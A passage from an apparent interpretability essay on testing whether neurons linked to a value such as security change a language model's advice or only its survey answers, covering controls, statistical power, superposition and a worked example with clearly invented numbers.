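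**The scenario may not activate the neurons enough.** *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because its activation depends on the context. Researchers can remove this dependence by adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream at a fixed strength. If this changes the advice but multiplying the activations does not, the neurons can influence the advice but normally don't, because the message about the start-up activates them too weakly.

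**The model may already be at its limit.** If a model recommends the safe option in 95 of 100 cases, an edit can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. Models choose between options through log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of an option. An edit that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but one of 95% only to 98%. Researchers should therefore choose dilemmas on which the unedited model is divided. They should also suppress the neurons as well as amplify them, because suppression can still lower a high rate substantially.

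**The measure may be too crude.** Suppose the unedited model recommends the safe option in 40 of 100 messages and the edited one in 50. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a real shift of ten points could easily look like chance. With 1,000 messages, the margin is about four points, and using the same messages for both versions usually reduces it further. A statistically insignificant result supports premise 3 only if the margin is narrow enough to exclude any shift the researchers would consider important.

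If the advice still doesn't change after these checks, the disposition hypothesis is false for these neurons and this range of situations. A defender could propose a narrower disposition, for example one limited to physical danger, but would have to specify the situations in which it should appear.

### Why success can mislead

A positive result would not by itself show that the neurons govern behaviour, because neurons that only affect value vocabulary would also make the edited model's replies look more security-minded. How much the result proves depends on how much more likely it would be if the neurons govern behaviour than if they only affect vocabulary.

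All the probabilities in the following table are invented. The table assumes that a disposition and a vocabulary effect are the only possibilities and that they were equally likely before the test.

| Test | Chance of success if disposition | Chance of success if vocabulary | Probability of disposition after success | Probability of disposition after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the reply that expresses security more | 0.90 | 0.80 | 53% | 33% |
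| Count of recommendations, many messages | 0.80 | 0.10 | 89% | 18% |
| Count of recommendations, few messages | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |

In the first row, for example, the probability after success is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80) = 53%, barely higher than before the test. Counting recommendations is much more informative because a change in vocabulary would rarely change what the model recommends. With few messages, success is still good evidence, but failure proves little because the test would often miss a real disposition.

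Role-play is harder to rule out, because a model that starts playing a cautious person may really make more cautious choices. A model that plays a cautious person in every situation arguably just has a cautious disposition, and the difference would hardly matter to a user who takes its advice. It does matter if the model easily drops the role, so researchers should compare the size of the effect when the model speaks for itself, advises someone else and operates a tool.

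### Whether neurons are the right units

The argument so far depends on a set of neurons being a sensible thing to test. Many researchers have doubted this because single neurons often seem to respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. If values were represented this way, amplifying a neuron linked to the value of security would also amplify any other concepts it helps represent.

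In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting their positive and negative activations separately, and that roughly another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that these figures are rough and depend on what counts as one job. Many responses that seem unrelated are extensions of an original one. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain either sequence.

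*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what neurons add to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. However, labelling a neuron by what activates it can miss what it contributes. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, but the automatic description of its activity doesn't mention John. A neuron that is active on portraits of cautious people could likewise contribute something quite different from caution.

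The hypotheses would be easier to test if each neuron had a single function, but this would not support the disposition hypothesis over the others, because that function might be to recognise descriptions of cautious people.

The strength of the activation also matters. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the expert layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were in roughly the top or bottom 3% of their range. A security neuron that reaches those extremes on survey items but not on requests for advice probably has little effect on the advice. Overwriting its activation with an extreme value might change the advice, but would not show that the neuron normally shapes it.

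A single neuron is still unlikely to be the right unit for a value. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that about 100 neurons can be enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task. Advice about a job draws on far more information than a grammatical choice, so controlling it may well take more neurons.

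Model size complicates this further. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active to predict text almost as well as it does with all of them. The necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. An edit to a fixed number of neurons might therefore affect advice in a small model and fail in a large one simply because it changes a smaller share of the computation.

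Steering vectors avoid the problem of choosing a set of neurons, but they may be less specific. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to overlap in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, adding a vector to the stream could affect unrelated concepts more easily than changing well-chosen neurons would.

To test whether a transfer failed because they edited too few neurons, researchers can rank the neurons, edit the top 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and record the effects on ratings and advice each time. If editing 100 neurons changes the ratings but changing the advice takes 1,000, the failure at 100 would be due to the number of neurons edited, not to answering style.

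### The controls

A convincing experiment needs controls for both kinds of mistake:

| Control | How to apply it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | Choose neurons from the same layers with similar activity, and make their change to the residual stream equally large | Whether any disturbance of this size would do the same |
| Reverse-worded items | Add portraits of people who do not care about security | Whether the model just agrees more |
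| Ratings without values | Ask how well "large" describes various animals, on the same six-point scale | Whether the edit changes how the model uses the scale |
| Action without prose | Give the judge only the option chosen, and vary which option means "yes" | Whether the choice changed or only the wording |
| Suppression | Reduce the same neurons' activations | Whether the unedited model relies on them |
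| Neurons found with scenarios | Apply an equally large edit to neurons found with requests for advice | How large an effect is achievable on the same test |

The random neurons have to match the value neurons closely. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, even the comparison directions affected the answer in some conditions. Changing the random neurons much less than the value neurons cannot show what a general disturbance would do.

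Suppressing the neurons is the most direct test of whether they *govern* behaviour. If amplification makes the advice more cautious but suppression leaves it unchanged, the neurons can push the model towards caution, but its usual level of caution doesn't seem to depend on them. Other neurons could be compensating for the suppressed ones, so the researchers should also suppress larger sets before drawing that conclusion.

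### A worked example

Suppose a researcher uses survey items to find one set of security neurons and requests for advice to find another. The researcher edits both sets by the same amount and tests the effects on a questionnaire and on 400 new messages. All the numbers here are invented, and the researcher has already subtracted the effects of editing random neurons.

| Neurons edited | Security score on the questionnaire | Safe option recommended |
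|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 50% |
| Found with survey items | 1.00 | 56% |
| Found with scenarios | 0.76 | 62% |

The two tests have different units, so the researcher divides each change by the standard deviation of the unedited model's results. This is 0.60 points for the questionnaire, across different wordings of the prompt. For the advice, it is 30 percentage points, across the model's probability of recommending the safe option in each message. The survey neurons' effect on the questionnaire is then (1.00 − 0.40) / 0.60 = 1.0. The four standardised effects make a two-by-two table:

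| Neurons found with | Tested on the questionnaire | Tested on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Survey items | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Scenarios | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The simplest transfer ratio divides the survey neurons' effect on advice by their effect on the questionnaire:

T = 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.20

A ratio below 1 is normal even in people. Ajzen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that changed people's intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and their behaviour by 0.36, a ratio of about 0.55. Intentions are also much closer to behaviour than general values are.

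T has a weakness, because it depends on how much the model's ratings vary. If the standard deviation on the questionnaire were 0.30 instead of 0.60, the survey neurons' effect on it would double and T would fall to 0.10, although the edit had changed the advice by exactly as much. The neurons found with scenarios help to solve this problem. The researcher can multiply the two effects on the diagonal from survey to advice and from scenario to questionnaire, and divide by the product of the other two:

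R = (0.2 × 0.6) / (1.0 × 0.4) = 0.30

Each test appears once in the numerator of R and once in the denominator, so its standard deviation cancels out, as does the overall strength of each edit. R would still be 1 if the survey neurons were uniformly weaker or advice were uniformly harder to change. A value below 1 means that each set of neurons works relatively better on the kind of material used to find it.

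Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern. The effects in each cell are for the questionnaire first and advice second:

| Hypothesis | Survey neurons | Scenario neurons | T | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both searches find the same disposition | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Survey items find only an answering style | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Survey items find a mixture | 1.0 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
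| The advice test is insensitive | 1.0 / 0.0 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 0.00 | Undefined |

T will be zero if the survey neurons control only an answering style, but also if the test is too insensitive to detect an effect. A researcher who tests only the survey neurons can't distinguish these cases. Testing the scenario neurons as well can help, because they change the model's advice only if the test is sensitive enough. If neither set has an effect, the researcher can add a prompt that tells the model to put safety first. If the advice then changes, the test works, and the earlier results count against both sets of neurons.

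R could be close to 1 even if the model's recommendations did not change. This could happen if both searches found neurons for value vocabulary and an LLM judge scored the replies for how strongly they expressed security. A high R is meaningful only if the measure of behaviour is sound, so this example counts recommendations.

The invented results fit a mixture best. The survey neurons had half as much effect on advice as the scenario neurons, so they are relevant to behaviour. But the edit changed the recommendation in only about 6% of messages, even though the security score rose by a standard deviation. The woman at the insurance company would probably get the same advice unless the model had been almost undecided about her case.
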